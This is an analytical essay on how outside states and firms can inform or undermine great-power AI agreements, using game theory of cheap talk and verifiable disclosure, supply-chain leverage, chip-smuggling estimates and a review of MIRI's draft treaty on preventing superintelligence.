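The probabilities of objecting used above for the rival and the friend were assumptions. Game theory can be used to derive something like them from the speaker's interests, at least for *cheap talk*, meaning a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that the listener cannot check.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the standard model. A speaker knows something that the listener does not and sends the listener a message. The listener then takes an action that affects them both. Each knows what the other wants.

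Suppose an agreement has a defect whose seriousness lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants the response to equal the seriousness of the defect, while the speaker always wants it to be 0.1 stronger. If the listener took exact reports at face value, a speaker who had found a defect of 0.3 would report 0.4. The listener would learn to subtract 0.1, the speaker would then add 0.2, and soon the listener could learn nothing from the exact figures.

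The speaker can still report honestly if the report is vaguer. It says "minor" if the defect is below 0.3 and "serious" if the defect is above 0.3. The listener responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 for "minor" and 0.65 for "serious". A speaker who has found a defect of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two messages. With a smaller defect the speaker prefers the response to "minor", and with a larger one it prefers the response to "serious", so it has no reason to lie in either case.

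Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, a speaker in equilibrium always divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range contains the true one. In the simple version, a speaker who wants only 0.05 more than the listener can use three ranges. One who wants at least 0.25 more can't credibly use even two, and the listener should ignore the message. Crawford and Sobel also showed, under further assumptions, that the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist and supplied a correct version, so the theorem stands.

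In the example, "minor" covers less than a third of the scale and "serious" covers the rest. A speaker who wants to exaggerate therefore tells the listener more by calling a defect "minor" than by calling it "serious".

The model also assumes that the speaker is better informed than the listener, but an excluded government often isn't. Japan knows a lot about what its own makers of chip equipment will do, but it has no special knowledge of whether Washington will call Beijing after an AI accident. If Japan predicted that the two powers would stop using their channel, the likelihood ratio could be close to 1 even though Japan is friendly and sincere. Migrow, Park and Squintani study the trade-off between friendliness and knowledge in *The Choice of Political Advisors* (2025). In their model, a leader can consult an aligned adviser, who knows less or may only repeat what others know, and a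 better-informed adviser with a stronger bias. In some cases the leader does best to drop the aligned adviser, because that keeps the better-informed one truthful.

### Approval from a rival, opposition from a friend

Myers (1998), following a 1985 model by Calvert, argues that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one, because an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser is a warning that a neutral adviser couldn't give. If an official who favours nearly every military operation opposes a proposed one, the president should probably worry more than if the objection came from someone who opposes half of them.

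The political scientist Terrence Chapman applied this reasoning to the UN Security Council. The public knows less than its government about what a military operation will involve, so it may look to the Council for information. If members who usually resist the use of force approve the operation, it is probably moderate. If they oppose it, the public can attribute that to their usual reluctance. When the Council generally shares the government's aims, the public learns little from its approval, which everyone expected, but its opposition suggests that something is wrong.

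Chapman tested part of this in 2009, using changes in American presidents' approval ratings around the start of military disputes between 1946 and 2001. He measured how far the foreign policy preferences of the Council's veto-holding members were from those of the United States. A supportive resolution was associated with a significantly larger change in ratings when that distance was greater. This is hard to explain if the Council's approval only confers general legitimacy, because its effect should then be much the same whoever the members are.

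The test measures Americans' opinion of their president, so it doesn't show that the operations a distant Council approved turned out better. A distant Council may also approve force only when the case for it is unusually strong, and the public might have rallied in those cases without a vote. The main finding concerns approval by a distant body, while the claim that a friendly body's opposition is especially informative depends more on the theory.

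Fey, Jo and Kenkel (2015), in *Information and International Institutions Revisited*, found mistakes in Chapman's 2007 formal model of that theory, but they do not dispute the 2009 test. In the model, a leader and the Council's pivotal member both know how far a proposed policy departs from the status quo, but the public doesn't. The leader can propose the policy alone or through the Council, and the public then supports or opposes it.

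Fey and colleagues show that what Chapman presented as equilibria are not equilibria, because at least one player could always do better by acting differently. They also show that the public in his model ignores what it could learn from the leader's choice between acting alone and going through the Council. If leaders act alone only when a policy is relatively extreme, the public should treat acting alone as a sign of an extreme policy. After correcting the errors, they found equilibria in which the Council's preferences make no difference. In one, the leader always acts alone, with public support. In another, the leader always goes through the Council, and the public opposes the policy whatever the Council announces. They say they can't rule out other equilibria that would fit Chapman's conclusions.

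Chapman and Pascoe (2015) accept the corrections and supply an equilibrium of that kind in *Information and Institutions Redux*. In the original model, a Council member suffered a penalty if it opposed a policy and then let it go ahead. To avoid the penalty, members would vote for policies they disliked, so the public learned nothing from their votes. Chapman and Pascoe remove the penalty, which they think is unrealistic. France opposed the Iraq war in 2003, did little to obstruct it afterwards, and apparently suffered little harm to its reputation. Once members can object freely, the public learns from their votes again. The public follows the Council's approval but sometimes disregards its opposition.

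So a hostile body's approval can be informative, but it may not be, and much depends on whether the speaker is free to object. Allies that depend on American chips may not be free to. Suppose the friendly outsider fears losing its chip licences and objects only a fifth as often as before, with probability 0.1 if the agreement will fail and 0.02 if it will hold. The ratio of these probabilities is still 5, so an objection still raises the estimated chance of failure from 40 to 77 per cent. But silence now lowers it only to 38 per cent.

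A rival's objection can be evidence that a pact will hold. A Council member that dislikes war will vote against an operation that goes too far, so its approval is evidence that the operation is restrained. By contrast, a rival that would suffer under an effective chip pact should be content to see a feeble one signed, and may be more likely to object to a pact that it expects to work. Suppose it objects with probability 0.95 if the pact will hold and only 0.6 if the pact will fail, because a pact that is about to collapse isn't worth opposing. The likelihood ratio for failure is then 0.63, and the objection *lowers* the estimated chance of failure from 40 to about 30 per cent. Which way a hostile state's objection should move the estimate depends on what that state fears.

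### Acts that cost something

A *costly signal* is an act that would not be worth doing for someone who did not believe what it conveys. The best-known example comes from the economist Michael Spence's account of higher education. As Milgrom (1981) describes it in *Good News and Bad News*, talented workers get an education to try to show employers their talent. A degree works as a signal if it takes less effort for talented workers than for others, so that the others don't find it worth getting.

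A state that doubts an agreement can show it by spending money on the assumption that the agreement will fail. For example, a government that gets its AI chips through a pact with a larger power might be able to build up a reserve of chips for $10 billion. The reserve would be worth $15 billion if the pact failed and $3 billion if it held. If the government puts the chance of failure at *p*, its expected gain in billions of dollars is 15*p* + 3(1 − *p*) − 10, which is positive only when *p* is above about 58 per cent. Buying the reserve therefore shows that the government thinks failure more likely than not, which a press release would not show, because the government could issue one whatever it believed.

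How much such an act reveals about a government's expectations depends on more than its price. If the purchase also frightened the larger power into concessions worth $2 billion, the government would buy at any *p* above 42 per cent. If there were no concessions, but the country's universities and companies could use the chips, so that the reserve was worth $9 billion even if the pact held, the threshold would fall to 17 per cent. Subsidies for a domestic chip industry are very expensive, but they often reveal little about a government's expectations, because it might want the industry whatever it thinks of the pact.

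Even a convincing signal reveals only what the government believes, and the government may be sincerely wrong. Only a record of forecasts can show how accurate such beliefs usually are.

Many statements fall between cheap talk and costly action. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models a speaker with two channels, one on which words are free and one on which misreporting brings some loss. As that loss shrinks, the model comes arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. A minister who gives a forecast to a parliamentary committee, and may have to answer for it later, risks a little more by being wrong than an anonymous official briefing a newspaper. A listener can give the minister's words slightly more weight, though not much if ministers in that country rarely suffer for bad forecasts.

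### Evidence that a speaker can hide but not invent

Some objections come with documents, test results or trade figures, and these fall under another branch of the theory. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that most models of direct communication either deal with cheap talk or assume that the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Under the second assumption, a listener can sometimes learn everything the speaker knows, even from a single, thoroughly biased speaker.

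The reasoning is known as the unravelling argument, and *Verifiability and effective persuasion* (2023) credits it with many of the results in which a speaker ends up revealing everything. Suppose a rival has examined an agreement's inspection system and found between zero and three flaws. It can prove any flaw it found but can't make one up, and it wants the agreement to look as bad as possible. If it found three flaws, it will show all three, so a listener who sees fewer concludes that it didn't find three. A rival that found two then has nothing to gain by hiding one, so it shows both. By the same reasoning, a rival that found one will show it. If the rival shows nothing, the listener can infer that it found nothing.

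The listener has to know that the rival examined the system, which way the rival wants to push the estimate, and what evidence it could have produced. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom, on which courts with opposing lawyers depend, that competition between interested parties can replace this knowledge. They found that a listener who understands the speakers' strategies, and is well informed about the issue and what the speakers want, may not need competition at all. For a listener who lacks that understanding or information, competition is not generally enough. It can reduce or remove the need for such knowledge if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the listener is trying to promote the speakers' own welfare. In other settings the listener needs both competing speakers and a well-developed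 scepticism.

In the favourable case, Gentzkow and Kamenica argue, the truth comes out if for every possible truth there is some speaker who wants it known. The parties to an AI agreement want everyone to know if it is working, and their rivals want everyone to know if it isn't. But someone who wants the truth known must also have the evidence. Suppose Washington and Beijing both quietly stop reporting AI accidents to each other. Neither wants this known, and the governments that would love to reveal it can't see that the reporting has stopped, so even fierce argument between the parties and outsiders would not expose this kind of breakdown.

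Competition can even reduce what speakers reveal. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies each decide whether to disclose how well their own drug works for each patient. Each drug has a 20 per cent chance of working well for any patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if they have good reason to think it works. If neither company discloses anything, each sells to 25 per cent of patients. If both disclose, each sells to 34 per cent. But if only one discloses, its sales fall to 20 per cent and its competitor's rise to 40 per cent, because patients who learn that the first drug won't help them try the other. So neither company discloses, although both would sell more if both did. If each company could also publish results about the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

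Two blocs that could each publish only their own compliance records might end up in the same trap, and the obvious remedy is to let each inspect the other. The model leaves out some things that matter to states, since its speakers start with no private information and can disclose at no cost. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, under some conditions a speaker reveals less if others reveal more, and an additional speaker can leave the listener worse off. This plausibly applies to intelligence about another country's data centres, because publishing it can expose the source and each government may hope that another will take that risk.

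### Testimony and arguments

When a government says that an agreement will fail and gives no reason, the listener has only its *testimony*, whose value as evidence depends on how likely that government was to say so. A listener may be able to check an *argument*, and after that it hardly matters who made it. For example, the Tribune complained that nobody had defined an AI incident, and anyone can look for a definition in what Washington and Beijing published about their channel.

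The missing definition, once checked, has its own likelihood ratio. The newspaper was likely to mention it whether or not the channel would fail, so the mention itself adds almost nothing. A listener who refuses to look at the announcement because the newspaper is biased throws away evidence that takes almost no effort to collect. Counting the same gap again each time another critic mentions it would be just as much of a mistake.

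Few objections can be checked in full. "Nobody has defined an incident, so nobody will use the channel" combines a fact with a prediction about how officials will behave. The prediction might be wrong, since officials can make a phone call without a definition, and readers have to judge it from what else is known about hotlines. Arguments about the speaker's own plans are even harder to check. Only Mistral knows how firmly it intends to keep developing its models if American companies slow down, so readers have to rely mostly on its testimony.

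A good reply to this is that interested speakers choose which arguments to present. Even if every argument survives checking, together they might give a false picture because the speakers left out the ones that pointed the other way.

The reply is right about some arguments, and a calculation shows how much selection can matter. Suppose an agreement has ten provisions, each independently sound or flawed. The chance that any given provision is flawed is 60 per cent in an agreement that will fail and 30 per cent in one that will hold. If a listener picks one provision at random and finds a flaw, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the listener's estimate that the agreement will fail rises from 40 to 57 per cent. Now suppose a rival has examined all ten provisions and shows the listener one flaw, and the listener has no idea whether the rival found others. Nearly every such agreement has at least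 one flaw, whether or not it will hold, so the ratio is only about 1.03. The estimate rises from 40 to just 41 per cent, even though the flaw is as real as in the first case.

The listener can do better by asking what the rival would have shown if it had found more. If the rival would have shown every flaw but shows only one, the other nine provisions are sound, and the chance of failure drops to about 1 per cent. Four flaws would still lower the estimate, to 27 per cent, while five would raise it to 57 and eight to 98. So an objector with every reason to exaggerate can reassure a listener who knows how thoroughly the objector searched. These figures are too extreme because the provisions of an agreement are not independent in practice, but they move the estimate in the right direction.

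When a speaker discloses only part of the evidence it might have, the listener suspects that it is hiding something unfavourable. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport 2025) shows that a listener who expects the speaker to have more evidence will be more sceptical of every message. A foreign ministry that can draw on an intelligence service and produces one vague complaint therefore deserves more suspicion than a doctoral student who produces the same complaint, because the ministry could probably have produced more. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé 2026) studies a speaker that investigates in secret and has only a limited ability to misreport what it finds. The listener is as sceptical as possible and, in equilibrium, learns everything the speaker discovered. However, a rival may never have investigated the provisions it expected to be sound, so the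 listener could still miss flaws in them.

A critic's selective choice of arguments matters much less when one argument is enough by itself. Suppose a treaty caps the computing power that a developer may use, and a critic shows that the inspectors have no way to measure computing power in rented data centres. If the critic is right, and nothing else in the treaty covers those data centres, the problem remains even if the critic left out good clauses on other subjects. The parties have every reason to point to a clause that closes the gap if one exists. If they have had a fair chance to answer and haven't, the critic's motives are no longer a good reason to set the argument aside.

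## How can an outsider make an agreement fail?

Some of the states and firms left out of an agreement could cause the failure they forecast. When Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, said that the company would not slow down, he was predicting something he controls. A listener therefore has to ask what these outsiders are able to do, as well as whether they are honest. Ability is often easier to check than honesty, since anyone can estimate how many chips Mistral would need to keep going.

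### The kind of benefit

An outsider's power depends first on what the agreement is supposed to provide. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each owner maintains the sea wall on his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so one owner who neglects his wall can flood everyone. Flood protection is a *weakest-link good*, a benefit that the least cooperative actor can destroy for everyone.

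Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, applied similar distinctions to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because any country that still had the virus could reinfect the others. Cutting a tonne of greenhouse gases has the same effect anywhere, so one heavy polluter reduces the benefit of other countries' cuts but doesn't cancel it. If an asteroid were approaching, one country with a good enough rocket could save everyone, whatever the others did.

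Only the United States and China have to take part in the US-China incident channel for it to work. Japan may resent its exclusion, but it can't stop them from using the channel. A ban on building a dangerous AI system is different if one such system could harm the whole world. The ban is then a weakest-link good, meaning that a single outsider can make it fail by building the system.

Suppose five states outside a ban could each build the system, and each refrains with probability 0.95, independently of the others. All five refrain with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so the ban fails nearly one time in four although each outsider looks safe on its own. For all five to refrain with probability 0.95, each would have to refrain with probability 0.99. If 0.95 is the probability for a single year, the chance that all five refrain for ten years is about 8 per cent. These figures overstate the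 risk if the outsiders tend to make the same choice. If all five would either build or refrain as a group, the chance that they all refrain is 0.95.

Hirshleifer also saw that people have less reason to neglect a weakest-link good than other shared benefits, because the owner of the lowest wall floods his own house. Similarly, a government that believed a system would endanger everyone, itself included, wouldn't want to build it. The 0.95 therefore depends heavily on whether the outsiders share the parties' view of the danger.

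### Building the restricted system

The most direct way to defeat a ban is to build what it forbids. An outsider would need chips, electricity, engineers and enough time to finish before the parties to the agreement stopped it.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, which researchers use as a unit of computing power, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, roughly 26,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months.

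More chips than that exist outside the two great powers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, reports in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the rest of the world has perhaps three million. China's share could be higher. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because they include only systems that researchers could verify.

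The three million chips are spread over many countries, whose governments do not control all of them. Most of the large clusters are elsewhere. Epoch AI found in May 2025 that Germany, Japan and France had only marginal shares of the world's cluster performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that customers can rent many clusters from abroad, so a cluster's location doesn't determine who uses it. Ownership is even more concentrated than location. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. American law can reach a chip that Microsoft owns in Sweden, though the Swedish government could seize it.

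So far, no outsider has used its chips to reach the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no developer based in those jurisdictions that had trained a model above California's computing-power threshold by 30 July 2026. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada came closest, but estimates put both below it. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the training compute of the frontier models in Epoch's database.

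It is less certain how long anyone else would take to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the next closest actor after the United States and China is likely "a couple of years" behind. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They base the estimate on comparisons of models by country published in 2025 by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, but test scores are an imperfect guide to how fast a government could move if it made AI a national priority.

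An outsider can also build on a model that someone else trained. Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), and anyone can download them and train them further. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) put the best open models, such as DeepSeek's, roughly half a year behind the frontier. A middle power that could never have trained such a model from scratch might still be able to improve one, and a ban signed today would not remove the copies people already have.

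Outsiders could have enough computing power for many more training runs in 2031 than they do now, even though their share of the world total probably won't rise much. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives Europe about 5 per cent in 2031 and the rest of the world, excluding the United States and China, 11 per cent. Together that is about 16 per cent, compared with 18 per cent now. But Stanford HAI found that the total had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and for a weakest-link good the number of chips an outsider holds matters more than its share.

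### Hosting what an agreement displaces

An outsider that can't build a frontier model itself may be able to host people who can. This kind of leakage requires a country with spare electricity and data centres, a law that permits the work, and companies able to move. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, expects technology companies to look for permissive jurisdictions when rules tighten. He is writing about regulation in general, though. The largest AI companies would find it hard to escape a rule that the US government wanted to enforce, because their owners, staff and biggest customers are American.

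Researchers may be easier to move than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and they report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. A country that attracted two hundred of these critical researchers with visas and good salaries could have the core of a frontier laboratory. Google DeepMind already has its headquarters in London, though its owner is American.

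The damage from leakage again depends on the kind of benefit. Suppose an agreement halts training on 100,000 H100 chips inside the parties' borders, and as a result training starts on 30,000 H100s elsewhere. If every chip counted equally, as every tonne of carbon does, the agreement would keep 70 per cent of its benefit. But 30,000 H100s are more than enough to train a model at California's compute threshold in three months. If even one model of that size were dangerous, the agreement would keep none of its benefit.

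American export controls on chips show how much can be smuggled past restrictions, although they are not an agreement. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Some of the evidence comes from chips diverted abroad and some from chips on sale in China, and Epoch AI warns that the same chips may appear in both.

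A country with weak customs checks can undermine an agreement without deciding to, and without ever objecting to it. Customs records suggest that this is one route to failure. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap doesn't show that the Malaysian government wanted the trade.

If the purpose of the controls is to keep the United States ahead, this smuggling has not defeated them, because the United States still has about seven times China's computing power. But smuggling on this scale would have defeated a ban on a dangerous system, since 660,000 chips are about 25 times the number in the example above.

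### Withholding an input

Few companies can make the parts that AI chips depend on. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them working. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

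A government that hosts one of these companies can use it as leverage if the buyers have no other supplier and the government can bear the lost sales and the buyers' anger. South Korea, for example, is home to the two largest memory makers, which gives it some influence over how much AI computing power China can produce. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

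Whether an outsider could make an agreement fail by withholding supplies depends on what the agreement is meant to do. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop training larger models, and the Netherlands then refused to sell lithography machines, the refusal would help them. It would hurt an agreement that promised more chips, such as one in which China accepted safety rules in return for supplies. If an agreement was meant to keep chips away from someone, an outsider could undermine it by selling to them.

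The supplier could also refuse to let inspectors in. A US-China limit on computing power would probably require someone to count new chips as they leave the factory, and the most important factories are in Taiwan, which Beijing does not recognise as a state. Taiwan could demand concessions in return for its cooperation, but only limited ones, because it needs Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals to make the chips, and American support for its defence. The Netherlands also has less freedom than ASML's monopoly suggests, because Washington claims authority over foreign-made equipment that contains American technology.

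AI Frontiers concludes that middle powers depend on what the great powers let them have, because they don't control computing power, model weights, or access to advanced systems. This is broadly true of finished AI but much less true of the supply chain, where several middle powers already have the kind of niche the article advises them to look for.

### Closing a market

An outsider with a large economy can refuse to buy AI models that meet only the agreed standard. Suppose the United States and China agreed on a common safety test and the EU thought it was too weak. The EU could bar any model that had passed only that test, and companies that wanted European customers would have to meet a stricter standard or give up the sales. To do this, the EU would need a law that applied to the developer, a market worth the cost of complying, and the willingness to go without good models while the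 dispute lasted.

Only the EU has much of that law. Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions they studied had provisions in at least three of four areas of AI governance, such as evaluation and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

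Christoph (2026) and Iradukunda (2025) disagree about how far European rules spread. When the EU passed its data protection law, many companies rebuilt their systems to comply and used the same systems everywhere. Christoph argues that AI is different because a company can sell the same model worldwide and give only its European customers the extra documents. But Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost more than applying the code everywhere.

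Both can be right about different rules. A rule that requires paperwork will have effects only in Europe, while a rule that requires a developer to change how it trains a model will affect every buyer. Training rules give the EU more power, but they also give a developer more reason to leave the European market.

Closing a market does little to undermine a ban on training. A laboratory that can't sell in Paris can still train in Texas, and if it has agreed not to train, it has nothing new to sell. This tactic works best against agreements whose benefits are commercial. Washington wants its partners to build on American AI, and they can thwart that plan by buying elsewhere. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* quotes Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, who expects that much of the world will, at the margin, prefer Chinese open-weight models after Washington's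 sudden restriction on Anthropic's models. That week, 35 countries had signed an American declaration on AI opportunity, but it didn't oblige them to buy anything.

### Working on the parties themselves

An outsider with no chips and a small market can still try to turn a party against the agreement. It needs people inside that party who already share its goal, and a decision made by only a few people. An American treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 of 100 can block one. An arrangement like the incident channel needs no vote, so an outsider could end it by persuading the president.

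Lobbying works best when it appeals to the interests of the party being lobbied. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, was in Washington for government meetings when he told Axios that the United States needed its technology deployed around the world to maintain its economic weight and even its national security. The Emirates would receive some of that technology. American chip companies also want foreign sales, and AI Frontiers describes an administration divided between commercial and strategic aims, so an official like Sharaf can build on existing support.

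An outsider can also give a party a reason to leave. For example, Washington's treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles didn't cover China's, which gave Washington an extra reason to abandon the treaty. With AI, the outsider would only have to appear close to building the forbidden system. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day weigh the risk of somebody's secret project against the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

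An agreement might fail merely because a party comes to doubt that outsiders will hold back. Suppose a party loses 1 by restraining itself and gains 3 if none of five outsiders builds the system, but gains nothing if any of them does. Leaving gives the party 0. If each outsider independently refrains with probability 0.95, the party expects 3 × 0.77 − 1, or about 1.3, and stays. If somebody persuades it that the probability is only 0.8, the chance that all five refrain is 0.33. The party's expected gain then drops just below zero and it leaves, ending the agreement even though no outsider has built anything.

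An outsider could cause an agreement to break down among its own parties. This is the only way a public prediction of failure can be enough to make an agreement fail, provided that a party believes the prediction.

### Why an outsider might want the agreement to last

Outsiders often have a good reason not to use any of these routes, because they benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves. Barrett's work on self-enforcing agreements, which began in the 1990s with pollution treaties, gives a simple model of this. A self-enforcing agreement doesn't rely on punishment. Each state does what suits it, so the agreement lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

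In a simple model with ten identical states, each state that restrains itself loses 1 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. A state acting alone won't restrain itself, because it would lose 1 to gain 0.3. The members of an agreement, however, decide together and count the benefits to one another. If *k* states restrain themselves, each of them gets 0.3*k* − 1 and each outsider gets 0.3*k*.

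| States that restrain themselves | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | no outsiders |

With three members, each would lose, so they would give up. With four, each gains 0.2, and all four stay because if one left, the other three would give up and the leaver would get 0. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it would get 0.5 inside and gets 1.2 outside. For the same reason, an agreement of five would lose a member. The stable agreement therefore has four members, and the ten states together gain 8, compared with 20 if all of them took part.

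Each of the six outsiders gains six times as much as a member and loses all of it if the agreement collapses, so it has little reason to object. If an outsider objects anyway, the agreement is probably harming it in some way that this version of the model leaves out. This is an inference from the model rather than an observation of governments, and Barrett was trying to explain participation, not complaints.

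The members could penalize outsiders, perhaps by refusing to sell them chips. A penalty of 1 leaves each outsider with 0.2, which is still better than having no agreement. But it would get 0.5 as a fifth member, so it will ask to join. A penalty of 1.5 leaves it with −0.3. If the members then refuse to let it in, it would be better off if the agreement failed. In this model, any penalty above 0.7 makes joining the better choice, however many others have joined. Barrett later argued that trade restrictions can bring everyone in this way, as long as the members would carry them out.

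The objections of 2026 partly fit this inference. The incident channel does not harm European governments, and none of them seems to have predicted that it would fail. The American chip rule harms China a great deal, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. A few cases chosen after the event can illustrate the inference but can't confirm it.

The inference can be badly wrong, because an outsider that benefits from an agreement may also object to it. An outsider that gains 1.2 from an agreement would lose that gain if the agreement failed, so if it notices a flaw it may speak up to save the agreement. Someone relying on the model would then mistake a supporter's warning for a complaint about harm. Objecting also has almost no downside, so an outsider that is already doing well may complain in the hope of doing better. Mensch's attack on the American safety debate may be an example, since Mistral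 stood to gain from a slowdown by its rivals.

The states in the model are identical and all benefit from restraint, which may not be true of AI. A country hoping to buy better diagnostic systems for its hospitals could lose if the United States and China stopped building better models, even if nobody penalised it. The model also doesn't cover a weakest-link good, where four restrained states achieve nothing if a fifth builds the dangerous system. In that case, an outsider that breaks the ban removes the benefit of restraint for every state, including itself.

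The model is useful to listeners because it prompts them to look for the cost. If nobody can find one, the objection deserves more attention.

### How the MIRI draft treats non-parties

Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement in November 2025 that deals with outsiders in unusual detail. They say the political will for it doesn't yet exist, and no government has adopted it. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. It would have to last until people could build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

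The draft starts by denying non-parties the hardware. Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article VI, parties would by default refuse any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-party. They would also need authorisation to sell a non-party other advanced chips, defined as anything made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which would include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Non-parties could still rent computing power in monitored data centres, though Scher and colleagues suggest banning this too if necessary.

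Article X also encourages parties to use satellites and other intelligence to help detect dangerous AI activity in countries outside the agreement, but doesn't require it. If credible evidence showed that a state was trying to build superintelligence, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, parties would first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The same rules apply to parties that break the agreement.

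A state that withdrew from the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

In Barrett's terms, the draft sets the penalty for staying outside far above the benefit of free riding. That could bring in most states, as Scher and colleagues expect. They also offer rewards, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But members would also give up more than in Barrett's model. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council in which each has a veto, and the council could amend the agreement without the other parties' votes. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve in writing any training run above 10²² operations, wherever it took place. Sales of chipmaking equipment between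 parties would also need both countries' consent.

If the Dutch government joined, it would therefore give Washington and Beijing a veto over each of ASML's most important sales. The draft depends on Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation, but at first it gives neither a seat on the council that makes the decisions. Scher and colleagues leave room for the council to admit states with particular leverage over AI, and the Netherlands would have good reason to insist on admission before signing. For Taiwan, they propose a side arrangement like the one under which it accepts nuclear inspections.

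The military clause has a legal weakness. Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies to armed attacks, and training a model is not one in the ordinary sense. The parties could promise not to treat one another's strikes as aggression, but that promise wouldn't bind the country they bombed, which would keep its own rights under the Charter.

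Nearly every capable outsider would object to a great-power agreement on AI whether or not it would work, so a forecaster would learn more from their power to obstruct it than from their objections.

### Does an AI agreement have to be global?

Scher and colleagues say that an effective halt "must extend to all countries", but their own estimates suggest that this requirement is less absolute. They think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next actor would reach the same point in a couple of years, and superintelligence might still be some way beyond that point.

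A two-country halt would therefore delay advanced AI. A two-year delay might be enough to test a new safety method or set up an inspection system, and an agreement that promised only such a delay could succeed without France or India. The claim that outsiders can make an agreement fail is much stronger for a halt that has to last for decades, as in the MIRI draft, because even one country a few years behind would eventually catch up.

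Even then, the restrictions must cover "all countries" but don't need every country's agreement. Scher and colleagues believe that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could either bring in other potential developers or suppress their work. Most states have few AI chips and make none of the important parts, so a coalition of the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could probably prevent most other countries from building up large new stocks of chips. Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement also relies on this concentration of chip supply. It would let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified that state's rules for frontier AI.

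Controls on new supplies would not cover the chips that other countries already have, perhaps three million H100-equivalents. Someone would have to find and monitor the larger clusters of these chips, and would need the cooperation of the governments and companies that hold them. Judging by the smuggling figures, this would be difficult even for the United States.

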